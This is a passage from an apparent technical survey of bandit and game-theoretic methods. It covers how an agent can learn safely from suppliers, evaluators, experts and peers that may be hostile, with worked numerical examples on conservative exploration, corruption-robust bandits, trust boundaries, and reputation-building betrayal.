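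The agent aims to earn a payoff as well as survive. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to agents whose actions permanently change what they can do later. They compare the agent's total payoff with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If an agent enters a trap in the first round, the payoff it misses in every later round therefore counts against it, whereas under the lenient standard above it would count as a success. They prove that the average shortfall per round and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help both approach zero, under essentially the same conditions as before.

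Both may approach zero too slowly to be useful. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the share of questions shrinks only as T to the power −1/(2n + 2), where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, the bound after a million rounds is 3% when n is 1, but 53% when n is 10. Bringing it down to 1% with ten numbers would take 10⁴⁴ rounds. The paper acknowledges that the bounds are weak in such cases and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to recognize unfamiliar situations perfectly, and nobody knows how to make it do that. A supplier that wanted to do harm would presumably make its package look as familiar as possible.

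An agent with no mentor can refuse whatever it is unsure about, but it may then refuse many good items. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studies learners that may decline to classify an item when an adversary has corrupted some of the items. For any α between 0 and 1, there is an adversary against which a learner makes either on the order of T^α mistakes or T^(1 − α) needless refusals over T items. With 10,000 packages, again ignoring constants, keeping mistakes below about 10 can mean refusing 1,000 good packages. If the agent can tolerate only a fixed number of mistakes, however many packages arrive, it may have to refuse a fixed share of the good ones forever.

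Inspection can replace the mentor if the agent can examine a package without being exposed to it. In one such design, the agent picks an option each round and then decides at random whether to use it or only inspect it, inspecting more often when it thinks the risk is higher. With high probability, the lost payoff and the number of inspections both grow no faster than T^(5/6), where T is the number of rounds. This holds even if an adversary chooses the payoffs and risks, and even if a catastrophe is 10²⁰ times as bad as an ordinary gain is good. For a million rounds, T^(5/6) is 100,000.

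The agent needs to know a lot beforehand, though. It must have an option that never causes a catastrophe, which refusal usually provides. It also needs risk estimates that are never too low and, taken together, too high by no more than a fixed factor. An agent dealing with a new supplier lacks good estimates of that kind.

### Paying for exploration out of earnings

If the worst possible loss is large but limited, the agent can first accumulate enough payoff to absorb it. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't let its revenue fall more than 10% below the usual level at any point. Their rule is that the agent's total payoff must never drop below a share 1 − α of what the safe option would have earned by then. Any payoff above that share is the agent's *budget* for exploration. Each use of the safe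 option adds α times its payoff to the budget, so if refusal is the safe option, it must have a positive payoff or the agent could never experiment.

Suppose again that the agent earns 10 per period when it refuses, and let α be 10%. Its total must then stay at or above 9 per period. A refusal brings in 10 and adds 1 to the budget. Installing a clean package brings in 11 and adds 2, while installing a harmful one brings in 0 and takes 9 from the budget. The agent can therefore install a package only when the budget is at least 9.

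| Periods | What happens | Income | Budget afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–9 | Agent refuses | 10 each | 9 |
| 10 | Agent installs a harmful package | 0 | 0 |
| 11–19 | Agent refuses | 10 each | 9 |
| 20 | Agent installs a clean package | 11 | 11 |
| 21 | Agent installs a harmful package | 0 | 2 |

A supplier that sent only harmful packages could do damage once every ten periods, so the agent would lose exactly the 10% it had agreed to risk. If the supplier never did harm, the agent would wait nine periods, giving up a total gain of 9, and then install everything. This version of the rule works however the supplier chooses its packages, so it also protects the agent against a strategist.

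Saving up increases regret by an amount that depends on how the agent does it. The simplest method is to build up enough budget at the start to cover all later exploration, which multiplies the worst-case regret by a factor proportional to 1/α. Wu and colleagues do better by alternating between saving and exploring, as in the table, which only adds a fixed term to the usual regret, apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that some added term of this kind is unavoidable. If each option's average payoff stays the same, halving α roughly doubles the added term. If an adversary sets the payoffs, halving α roughly quadruples their bound on that term, and they leave open whether a better method could avoid this.

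Later work applies the same idea to more complicated problems. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) lets the agent apply what it learns about one option to others with similar features. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) covers agents whose actions affect the situations they meet later, where it is harder to define what counts as doing worse than the safe option.

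This depends on knowing the largest possible loss. Nine refusals were enough because the agent could lose at most 10 on a package. If it could lose 1,000, it would need 999 refusals before its first trial. If it wrongly believes that 10 is the limit and installs a package that loses 1,000 in period 10, its budget falls to −990, and it needs another 990 refusals to return to zero. A ruined agent cannot recover at all, because it no longer has an income to save from.

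The rule's protection also depends on whether it limits actual or average losses. Wu and his co-authors apply their limit to the averages when each option's average payoff is fixed. A supplier whose packages do harm 2% of the time brings the agent's average income to 10.78, which is above 9, so an agent that knew this could install every package without breaking the rule. But one harmful package would still take 9 from its actual budget. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the payoffs the agent actually receives and recommends this for fields such as health care and investment.

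### Refusing, asking or shrinking the dealing

The agent can sometimes make the worst case smaller instead of saving up for it. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule in which each action's expected payoff must reach the required share of the safe option's, so past gains can't offset a bad gamble. If this rule were applied to worst cases instead of averages, with the same income and α, the agent could risk at most 1 in any dealing. It could still try the supplier by running a package on a tenth of its work, for a gain of 0.1 or a loss of 1.

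A small trial of this kind can be very valuable. The earlier supplier was either always good or always harmful, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a recoverable loss of 10. If the agent makes the first dealing a tenth of the usual size and continues at full size if it goes well, the threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.10. If a full-sized package could lose 1,000, a trial at a thousandth of the size would lower the threshold from 0.99 to 0.10.

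Cohen and his co-authors see something similar in parenting. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child can explore and perhaps break an arm, but not a neck. Small accidents may also teach caution about larger ones. Plaut and his later co-authors suggest that a bad case of food poisoning may make someone more careful about food, although their model doesn't yet include this kind of learning.

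Limiting dealings with a counterpart doesn't always limit the harm it can do. A software package that can read one administrator password may be able to do as much damage if the agent uses it for a tenth of its work as if the agent uses it for everything. A small trial also reveals little about a supplier that waits for larger stakes before doing harm.

If the agent can't make the dealing smaller, it can ask a mentor, if the answer is worth more than the mentor's time. Suppose the agent believes a product line has a 0.8 chance of being safe, and an unsafe package would ruin the agent. It would refuse without help, because 0.8 is below the threshold of 0.91. A reliable answer about one package is then worth at most 0.8, which may be less than an expert's time is worth. An answer that covers the whole product line is worth 8 at a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent's belief were 0.95, it would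 be willing to install the packages without asking, but a reliable answer about the line would still be worth 5, because it would remove a 5% chance of losing an income worth 100.

So refusal makes sense only when the possible harm is ruinous, the agent can't reduce it, and nobody reliable can answer the agent's questions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell similarly suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes use of AI altogether if no mentor can handle it safely. The agent can make an exception only if it already has good reason to put its belief above y/(g + y), because it can't safely raise that belief by trying the packages.

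## Learning which of a counterpart's offers are beneficial

A supplier can offer one kind of package that helps an agent and another that harms it. An agent that accepts or refuses all of the supplier's packages either takes the harmful ones or loses the good ones. It can do better by treating each kind of package as a separate arm of the bandit, with refusal as another arm whose reward is always 0.

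Suppose the supplier offers chart, map, form and login packages, and the agent can install one package per period. The agent runs each package in an isolated copy of its system, so a harmful one wastes a period's work, a loss of 1 instead of 10. A clean package is still worth 1, so a kind of package is worth installing if more than half of that kind are clean. After 20 periods the agent has the following record.

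| Kind | Installed | Clean | Share clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chart | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Map | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Form | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Login | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |

Charts look best, but the agent has tried only five maps, and maps may be better. The login packages are the harmful kind, though two bad results are weak evidence of that.

### Two rules for choosing among kinds

The *upper-confidence-bound rule*, or UCB, scores each kind by how good it could plausibly be, much as the Gittins index does for a very patient agent. In the version that Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, use as a yardstick, the score is

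share of clean results + c√(ln t / n),

where t is the current period, n is the number of times the agent has installed that kind, and c sets the weight of exploration. The agent chooses the kind with the highest score. Refusal needs no bonus, because its payoff is known. It scores 0.5, the share of clean packages at which a kind breaks even. With c = 1, the next five periods might go as follows.

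| Period | Chart | Map | Form | Login | Agent installs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | 1.45 | 1.58 | 1.34 | 1.23 | Map | Clean |
| 22 | 1.46 | 1.55 | 1.35 | 1.24 | Map | Harmful |
| 23 | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.25 | Chart | Clean |
| 24 | 1.45 | 1.39 | 1.36 | 1.26 | Chart | Harmful |
| 25 | 1.35 | 1.39 | 1.37 | 1.27 | Map | |

The agent starts with maps because it knows less about them, then switches to charts when a map package does harm. Meanwhile, the score for login packages rises slowly because ln t grows while n stays at 2, so the agent will eventually try another login package.

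*Thompson sampling* explores by chance instead. As *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the agent draws one possible version of the world at random from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best in that world. Here it draws a clean rate for each kind of package and installs one of the kind with the highest draw, or refuses if no draw is above 0.5. If it drew 0.78 for charts, 0.84 for maps, 0.35 for forms and 0.20 for logins, it would install a map package.

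The agent therefore chooses each kind with the probability that this kind is best. If it began with a uniform prior for every kind, in period 21 it installs a chart package with probability 71%, a map with 26%, a form with 2% and a login with 0.6%.

The two rules lose different amounts to a harmful kind of package. Suppose the supplier sells only login packages and all of them do harm. Over 100 periods, an agent using UCB installs 19, while one using Thompson sampling installs about five. If each harmful package again causes a loss of 10, the break-even share rises to 10/11. The UCB agent then installs six packages and loses 60, while the Thompson agent typically installs one or two. The Thompson agent does better partly because the uniform prior is pessimistic.

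Under either rule, the agent never permanently gives up on a kind. This keeps it from abandoning a good kind after bad luck, but it also makes both rules unsuitable when a package could ruin the agent, as the theorem of Cohen and his co-authors implies.

### Learning from similar offers

Thousands of product lines are too many for the agent to test separately. In a *contextual bandit*, the agent sees a description of each offer before it chooses, and it uses past results to judge new offers with similar descriptions. The description is a list, x, of numbers called features, such as a package's size, its age and what data it can read.

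A common method, LinUCB, assumes that the average payoff is a weighted sum of the features. The agent estimates the weights by regression on its past results and adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted payoff + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x).

Here α sets the weight of exploration, and A is a matrix that summarizes the features of every package tried so far. A package's bonus shrinks as more packages like it are tried.

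This method can badly mislead an agent whose supplier is honest only when little is at stake. Suppose the only feature, besides a constant, is the sensitivity of the data a package can read, rated from 1 to 10. The agent has installed 20 packages at level 1 and 20 at level 2, all clean. A straight line through these results predicts a payoff of 1 at every level. With α = 1, the bonus is 0.22 at level 1 and 2.69 at level 10, so a package that can read the most sensitive data gets by far the highest score.

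The agent has made two mistakes. It has assumed, without evidence, that the supplier will behave at higher levels as it did at levels 1 and 2. It has also treated not knowing what happens at level 10 as a reason to try it, which is sensible when a bad result does little harm and the supplier has no reason to wait until level 10 to cause harm.

A more cautious agent could subtract the uncertainty term instead of adding it, and install a package only if the result is above 0. It would then accept packages up to level 4, where the result is 0.19, and refuse those at level 5, where it is −0.12. If the packages at levels 3 and 4 were clean too, it could move further up. But a supplier that does harm only from level 8 upwards would look perfect through level 7. A fixed habit that depends on the stakes is enough to cause this problem, even if the supplier never reacts to the agent.

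### When the reports of results are false

So far, the agent has seen for itself whether a package did harm. Often it has to rely on reports instead, such as customer ratings or someone else's test results, and some of these may be false.

Research on *corruption-robust bandits* assumes that an adversary can falsify a limited amount of feedback. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Wang and Fang, 2025) uses a model in which payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Before each choice, the adversary may shift the average payoff of any arm, and the largest shift in that round counts against a total budget C, which the agent doesn't know. The adversary knows the agent's method and the probability with which it will choose each arm, but not which arm it will choose. The agent's regret depends on the true average payoffs, not the falsified ones.

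No method can keep the damage from growing in proportion to C, because an adversary with a budget of C can hide all differences between the arms for about C rounds, leaving the agent to guess. In the earliest robust algorithms, C multiplied the whole regret bound, so even a little corruption raised the bound a lot. In later algorithms, C is a separate term added to the ordinary regret.

Liu and his co-authors analyse an algorithm called SAMBA, in which the agent keeps a probability for each arm and adjusts it slightly after each result. Suppose the leading arm has a probability of 0.7, three others have 0.1 each, and the step size is 0.1. If one of the three yields a reward of 1, its probability rises to 0.11. If the leading arm yields a reward of 1, the probability of each other arm falls by about 0.0014. About seven successes of the leading arm therefore undo one false success for a bad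 arm. The agent stores only these probabilities, so a false report affects it once and the effect then fades.

Liu and colleagues prove that SAMBA's regret is at most on the order of K log T/Δ + C/Δ, where K is the number of arms, T is the number of rounds, and Δ is the gap in average payoff between the best and second-best arms. The best earlier algorithms of comparable simplicity had a bound on the order of K(log T)²/Δ + C. The table compares the two bounds for 4 arms, a gap of 0.1, and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

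| Corruption budget C | Earlier simple algorithms | SAMBA | Lower bound for any algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,390 | 370 | 370 |
| 100 | 3,490 | 1,370 | 470 |
| 1,000 | 4,390 | 10,370 | 1,370 |

SAMBA has a better guarantee than the earlier algorithms when the corruption budget is below about 340, and a worse one above that. At a budget of 1,000 its guarantee is uninformative, because an agent can't lose more than 10,000 in 10,000 rounds. The paper calls SAMBA asymptotically optimal, which is true only if one treats the gap as a constant. The step size also has to be small relative to the gap, which an agent facing a new supplier doesn't know. More complicated algorithms match the lower bound, but with them the agent has to solve an optimisation problem in every round.

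All these guarantees are useful only if the adversary stops at some point. If someone completely falsifies 10% of the reports, C is 1,000 after 10,000 rounds and 10,000 after 100,000. The bound on regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the agent is no longer guaranteed to learn anything.

### Learning when to trust each source

A source may lie about one subject in ten, year after year, and tell the truth about the rest. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) studies an agent that learns from several evaluators, either people or AI models, who are truthful in some contexts and biased in others. For example, an evaluator might answer questions about mathematics honestly but agree with whatever the agent already thinks about politics. Each evaluator's score for an action is the true payoff plus a bias and random noise. The bias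 depends on the evaluator, the context and the action. The agent normally sees only the scores.

Ghasemi and Crowley prove that if evaluators' biased scores make a worse action look best in some set of contexts, an agent that successfully learns to maximise the average score will keep choosing that action there. Its true regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If this happens in 10% of contexts and loses 0.5 each time, the agent loses about 500 over 10,000 rounds. More data doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more certain of what the evaluators say. The result also holds for the median.

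For example, suppose a good package is truly worth 0.8 and a bad one 0.2, and ten evaluators rate both. Two are honest. Three are honest in some contexts but swap the two ratings in others. Five are yes-men who give everything a 1. When the three swap the ratings, the results are:

| | Good package | Bad package |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two honest evaluators | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Three contextual liars | 0.2 | 0.8 |
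| Five yes-men | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The mean score is higher for the bad package, and the median is the same for both. In contexts where all three evaluators are honest, the mean and median are both 0.9 for the good package and 0.6 for the bad one, so an agent that checked these evaluators only in harmless contexts would find nothing wrong with its method.

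The paper's remedy is an algorithm called CESA-LinUCB, which learns a *trust boundary* for each evaluator, separating the contexts where it is reliable from those where it isn't. Each round has four steps.

1. From the features of the current context, the agent estimates the probability that each evaluator is truthful there.
2. It chooses the action with the highest LinUCB score, given everything it has learnt so far.
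3. With a small probability, it finds out whether the action was really good, and moves each evaluator's boundary according to whether that evaluator's score agreed with the truth.
4. It updates its estimate of the action's payoff, giving each evaluator's score a weight proportional to the estimated probability from step 1.

When the agent is unsure about a source, it should lean towards distrust. Ghasemi and Crowley show that trusting a liar introduces an error that never averages out, while ignoring an honest evaluator only slows learning. If the agent uses a quarter of the honest data, its bound on regret doubles, but it still learns the right answer eventually.

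They also derive a bound on total regret of order √(T·v) + d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here T is the number of rounds, d is the number of features, and v is the VC dimension of the trust boundary, which measures how complicated the pattern of lying is. An evaluator's lies are easier to detect when its rule for lying is simple. Since the bound grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round goes to zero.

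The bound can't be right, because it has no term for how often the agent checks the truth, and an agent that never checked would have nothing to learn the boundaries from. The proof uses a standard result for learners who see the correct answer after every round, without adjusting it for an agent that sees the answer only occasionally.

The paper's simulations used 20 features, 5 actions and 10 evaluators in the same proportions as in the example above: 20% honest, 30% honest in only half of the space of contexts, and 50% yes-men. CESA-LinUCB's total regret levelled off at about 100, while a version with Thompson sampling reached about 750. An agent that used the median ended above 1,900, considerably worse than one that used the mean. The method failed when the agent checked the truth in fewer than 1% of rounds, but at 5% it did nearly as well as when the agent checked every time.

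The paper describes this as recovering the truth when 80% of evaluators are hostile, but the yes-men hinder averaging less than that figure suggests, because they add the same amount to every action's mean score. Which action looks best therefore depends only on the two honest evaluators and at most three liars. The liars' rule also has the same form as the boundary the algorithm fits, a flat surface dividing the contexts in two. A supplier whose rule had a different form would be harder to detect.

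The simulations also don't clearly show the agent using evaluators who are honest part of the time. The agent gave the honest evaluators about 60% to 80% of the total weight, and gave those who lied only in some contexts roughly as little as the yes-men. Ghasemi and Crowley suggest that these evaluators were often in contexts where they lied. The agent seems mostly to have found the two honest evaluators and ignored everyone else.

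The 5% figure also depends on how common the dangerous contexts are. If an evaluator lies about only 1% of packages and the agent checks 5% at random, it catches a lie about once in every 2,000 packages. The agent would do better to check more often where a false report could do the most harm.

### Modelling an expert instead of trusting it

The agent can also learn by watching someone who seems to know what to do. For instance, it might see how well another customer's software runs without knowing which packages that customer installed. Jarne Ornia and colleagues study a Thompson-sampling agent that sees the outcomes of an expert's choices but not the choices themselves. In each round, the agent can learn either from its own result or from the expert's.

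If the expert always chooses the best option, the agent can use the expert's outcomes to rule out every version of the world in which the best option would have produced different results. The bound on the agent's regret is proportional to the square root of its remaining uncertainty about which option is best. If four options are equally likely to be best, this uncertainty is 2 bits. If the expert's data narrowed them down to two equally likely options, 1 bit would remain and the bound would fall by about 29%. Under the paper's rule, the agent learns in each round from whichever source it expects to reduce this uncertainty more.

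The gain depends on how distinctive the best action's results are. In simulations with 500 possible worlds and 50 actions, an agent that chose its source in this way had 8% to 12% less regret after 2,000 steps than agents that used a single source. When the best action always gave a result that immediately identified the true world, regret after 500 steps was 99% lower than with ordinary Thompson sampling. When the best action's results looked the same in every world, the agent learned nothing from the expert's outcomes.

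An agent that naively trusts a bad expert can become confidently wrong. Suppose there are two possible worlds. In one, charts are the best kind and 90% of them are clean. In the other, maps are the best kind and 60% of them are clean. In both worlds, every other kind is clean 10% of the time. Charts are actually the best kind, but the expert chooses them only half the time, so half of its results are clean. An agent that assumes the expert always chooses the best kind sees five clean results in ten and concludes that maps are best, with odds of about 135 to 1.

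An agent that knew how the expert behaved would expect 50% clean results if charts were best and 35% if maps were, so the same ten results would give it odds of 1.6 to 1 in favour of charts, the correct answer. The evidence is now much weaker, which is reasonable for an expert that is wrong half the time.

An agent usually has to learn the expert's habits and the state of the world together. In the paper's method, the agent holds a joint belief about both and updates that belief with every outcome it sees. The researchers tested this with 20 actions and an expert that chose the best action half the time and a random one otherwise. In worlds where a truthful expert would have been very informative, the agent that assumed the expert was always right had persistently high regret. The agent that modelled the expert avoided this, mainly by no longer following the expert and relying on its own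 results. The experiment doesn't show that the agent learned from the expert's good choices.

The method assumes that the expert's habits are fixed and that the expert can't invent outcomes. The expert can choose badly, but the agent sees what really happened. The method offers less protection against advisers whose reports nobody can check, because they can also send false reports.

### How language-model agents choose among peers

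An agent built on a large language model won't necessarily follow any of these rules. Choi and colleagues tested whether such agents explore each other's abilities in a simple setting. A language model had to pass each of 50 arithmetic questions to either peer A, which answered correctly with probability 0.6, or peer B, which did so with probability 0.5. Before each choice, the model received a record of how often it had asked each peer and how often that peer had been right. The researchers also reminded it in the instructions that a peer it had rarely asked might deserve another try. They ran the test 30 times each with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

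All three models tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it. In many runs they chose peer A nearly every time, and in many others almost never. UCB mostly chose A but kept trying B now and then.

A model can end up with the worse peer without having judged badly. With 25 questions each, peer B would do at least as well as peer A in about 28% of runs, and choosing B every time gives only five fewer correct answers out of 50. Other versions of the test give stronger evidence of bad judgement. When peer A was right only 10% of the time and peer B 50%, Qwen still often gave A almost all of the questions. GPT-5 explored more than the other two models but also often settled on a peer too early.

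In a follow-up, Qwen could use an exploration rule but had trouble calculating it. One peer was now right 60% of the time and the other 40%. The researchers counted a run as locked in if Qwen chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds.

| How the agent chose | Runs locked in to the worse peer | Total regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions only | 50% | 20.0 |
| UCB formula in the instructions | 23.3% | 13.5 |
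| UCB scores from an external calculator | 0% | 9.9 |
| UCB without the language model | 0% | 9.8 |

The paper's remedy for more realistic tasks, MACE, also takes the choice of peer away from the language model. LinUCB makes the choice using nine features that describe how much a peer's answer differs from the agent's own and from everyone else's, how well the peer has done before, and how far the discussion has gone. The agent then reads the chosen peer's full answer and revises its own.

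Choi and colleagues compared MACE with three other ways of choosing a peer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from two passages, ten copies of Qwen each saw a different passage. On GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and Math500 (mathematics problems), the group consisted of GPT-5 and the small models Qwen, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. After a trial phase, the researchers froze what MACE had learnt and measured average accuracy on new questions.

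| Method | HotpotQA | GPQA | Math500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MACE | 26.9% | 57.6% | 68.3% |
| Model chooses, with instructions to explore | 24.3% | 46.0% | 60.3% |
| Random peer | 23.8% | 43.9% | 57.6% |
| Same neighbour every time | 24.7% | 45.2% | 54.2% |

The improvement on GPQA and Math500 is substantial, but most of it comes from weaker models. In the trial phase on GPQA, Qwen finished at 57.6% with MACE and 33.3% when it chose its own peers. GPT-5 finished at 66.7% with MACE, 65.7% when it chose its own peers, and 70.7% with random peers. It had little to learn from the others, though its own choices were odd. In one GPQA phase, it consulted Qwen in 294 of 297 interactions.

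MACE also depends on good feedback and a suitable exploration weight. In every round of the trial phase, it compared the revised answers with the correct ones. On HotpotQA, MACE did worse than choosing peers at random when the exploration weight α was reduced to 0.1. Values between 0.5 and 1 worked best.

The benefit was smaller when the peers were closer in ability. In a group made up of GPT-5, GPT-4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, regret was about the same with MACE as when the models chose for themselves. Final accuracy on GPQA was still higher with MACE (76.5% against 72.2%), but the comparison used only 99 questions. The researchers didn't run the two-peer test on the GPT-5.4 models, and newer models may explore better than the three they tested.

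The peers in these experiments were sometimes wrong but never hostile. If an agent settles on a counterpart after a few good results and ignores later evidence, as Qwen often did, a hostile supplier can win its business with a handful of clean packages.

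## Counterparts that change their behaviour when tested

A strategist's record looks like a benign supplier's until the strategist turns on the agent, so each clean package before then does not change the odds that the supplier is one rather than the other.

Suppose the agent gives a new supplier a 60% chance of being benign, a 20% chance of being openly hostile and a 20% chance of being a strategist. A benign supplier's packages do harm 2% of the time and an openly hostile one's 50%, while the strategist copies the benign rate. After five clean packages, the agent has nearly ruled out open hostility and puts the chance that the supplier is benign at 74%. After a thousand, that chance is 75%. It can never go higher, because benign suppliers and strategists do harm at the same rate, so the odds between them stay at 3 to 1.

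If the strategist sends no harmful packages while it waits, a long clean record eventually becomes evidence against the supplier. The agent's belief that the supplier is benign peaks at 72% after five clean packages, then falls to 67% after 20 and 28% after 100, because a benign supplier would probably have made a mistake by then.

People show a similar suspicion, and it can hurt honest counterparts. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don’t*, ran an experiment in which an adviser drew balls from a hidden pot and repeatedly told a guesser whether the pot was red or blue. Some advisers earned money only when the guesser named a particular colour. According to the theory, guessers with no other information should always have followed the advice, but they did so only about 75% of the time. They followed it less after the adviser changed answers, but also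 after the adviser gave the same answer many times in a row, so an honest adviser lost trust either way.

### Looking for a reaction

The agent can look for signs that the counterpart is reacting to it, instead of counting good and bad results. Albrecht and Stone note that early methods for modelling other agents assumed fixed behaviour because changes are hard to track, and they list changing behaviour among the field's open problems.

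*Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) defines friendly and hostile behaviour by how a counterpart reacts to the agent's strategy. It illustrates this with four two-armed bandits. In each round, the bandit secretly places a reward of 1 behind one of its arms, and the player pulls one arm. One player chooses by coin flip for 1,000 rounds. Another pulls the first arm 500 times and then the second arm 500 times. Both pull each arm about equally often, so they should earn the same on average from a bandit that doesn't react.

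Each bandit has a habit of placing the reward behind the first arm 40% of the time and behind the second 60% of the time. It knows the player's strategy, perhaps from experience or from spying, and departs from its habit according to the formula

probability of a placement ∝ habitual probability × e^(β × player's expected payoff from that placement).

A positive β makes the bandit friendly and a negative one makes it adversarial, while the size of β determines how far it departs from its habit. Suppose the player always pulls the first arm and β is −1. The first arm then has a weight of 0.4 × e⁻¹, or 0.147, against 0.6 for the second, so the player finds the reward about 20% of the time instead of 40%. The formula gives these average payoffs for the two players:

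| Bandit | β | Coin flips | Fixed order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Friendly | 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Adversarial | −1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The coin-flipping player can't tell the four bandits apart. To detect a reaction, the agent has to use at least two strategies and compare the results.

Ortega and Legg also suggest a more general test. If a counterpart doesn't react, then once we know what the agent did in a round, we learn nothing more about the counterpart's behaviour from the agent's strategy. If we do learn more, the counterpart must have information about that strategy.

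For example, the package agent could inspect half of its packages in some randomly chosen weeks and a tenth in the others, then compare how often the packages it installed without inspection did harm in each kind of week. Suppose 2 out of 100 did harm in the weeks of heavy inspection and 12 out of 100 in the other weeks. If the supplier's harm rate were the same throughout, a gap this large would occur only about 1% of the time, so the supplier is probably reacting to the inspections.

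This test has two weaknesses. The agent had to install 14 harmful packages to get a result, and the agent can detect a reaction only to something it has varied, so a supplier that ignores inspections and waits for access to the password store would pass. Ortega and Legg define attitudes for a single interaction and note that learning a counterpart's attitude from past dealings requires further assumptions, for instance that the attitude stays the same. A strategist violates that assumption when it turns on the agent.

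The agent's best strategy depends on the counterpart's attitude. The agent should be predictable with a friend, so that the friend can help, and should randomise against an adversary. In another of Ortega and Legg's examples, a bandit has four arms, and the arms with higher average payoffs also have less variable payoffs. The agent should pull the arm with the highest average if the bandit is indifferent, but an arm with more variable payoffs if the bandit is friendly enough, because in their model the bandit can improve those more easily. An agent that mistakes a friend for an indifferent counterpart therefore loses payoff too.

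Language models can sometimes recognise hostile behaviour from a record of past actions. In *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026), GPT-4.1 identified hostile teammates with 81% accuracy from ten rounds of behaviour, compared with 50% for guessing. As the records got shorter, the models soon labelled every teammate benign. Further training on a modest amount of data restored their performance, though they still raised some false alarms. The researchers reduce these by labelling a teammate hostile only after several suspicious rounds. This rule suits a saboteur who does a little damage every day, but it would miss a strategist who needs only one harmful round.

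### When a false friend cashes in

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) explains why an enemy would behave well for a long time. In its models, one party has to decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. An enemy therefore gains by giving accurate information or useful service, because this makes the first party rely on it later. It tells the truth until the stakes are high enough to justify a lie, and then uses the trust it has earned to deceive the first party.

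Even slight initial uncertainty about a counterpart's payoffs can give it a reason to build a reputation. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows this for a game with a fixed number of rounds, in which earlier theory held that players had no such reason.

Suppose a supplier earns 0.2 from each honest package and could earn 3 by betraying the agent once, for example by stealing its data. The agent would then refuse all further dealings. If the supplier's discount factor is 0.95, honest business is worth 0.2/0.05 = 4 to it. This is more than 3, so the supplier stays honest even if it cares only about itself. Sobel's theory justifies long-term arrangements without binding contracts in much the same way.

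If the agent places a single order s times the usual size, both of the supplier's possible earnings from that order are multiplied by s. Betrayal earns the supplier 3s, while honesty earns 0.2s now and keeps future earnings worth 0.95 × 4 = 3.8. The supplier betrays the agent if 3s > 0.2s + 3.8, which means s is above 1.36. An order 40% larger than usual is therefore enough to make the supplier steal, even after years of perfect service.

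The agent should therefore consider a supplier safe only for dealings of a certain size. A record of small orders is weak evidence of how the supplier will handle a large one, so the agent has to ask what the supplier could gain from betraying it this time.

### Starting small

A natural precaution is to start with small dealings and gradually make them larger, in the hope that a bad counterpart will give itself away while it can do little damage. The economist Joel Watson studied this approach in 1999 for two parties who are each unsure of the other's intentions. Whether a bad counterpart gives itself away that early depends on how fast the stakes grow.

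Suppose again that the supplier earns 0.2 times the stake by cooperating and 3 times the stake by betraying the agent once, but its discount factor is now 0.9. The stake is s in this period and grows by a fraction g each period. If the supplier betrays the agent now, it earns 3s. If it cooperates now and betrays the agent in the next period, it earns 0.2s now and 3(1 + g)s later, which is worth 0.9 × 3(1 + g)s today. Waiting is better when

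0.2 + 2.7(1 + g) > 3,

or when 1 + g is above 2.8/2.7, which is about 1.037. The supplier therefore betrays the agent at once if stakes grow by less than 3.7% a period.

If the stakes grow faster, waiting is better in every period, so the supplier waits for the largest stake. Once the stakes stop growing, it betrays the agent, because permanent cooperation is worth only 0.2/0.1, or 2 times the stake, and betrayal is worth 3 times the stake.

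The table below applies this to an agent that starts with dealings a tenth of full size and increases them at a steady rate. At full size, a good package is worth 1 to the agent and a betrayal loses it 10. The totals ignore discounting.

| Dealings before full size | Growth per dealing | When the strategist betrays | Agent's gains before that | Agent's loss | Net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
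| 10 | 26% | First full-sized dealing | 3.5 | 10 | −6.5 |
| 25 | 9.6% | First full-sized dealing | 9.3 | 10 | −0.7 |
| 50 | 4.7% | First full-sized dealing | 19.1 | 10 | +9.1 |
| 75 | 3.1% | First dealing | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the first row, the agent learns nothing about the strategist during probation, which only delays the betrayal until it can do the most damage. In the last row, the strategist reveals itself immediately and the agent loses 1. In the third row, the agent surprisingly comes out ahead even though the strategist eventually betrays it. That betrayal is acceptable if 10 is the largest possible loss, but not if it could ruin the agent.

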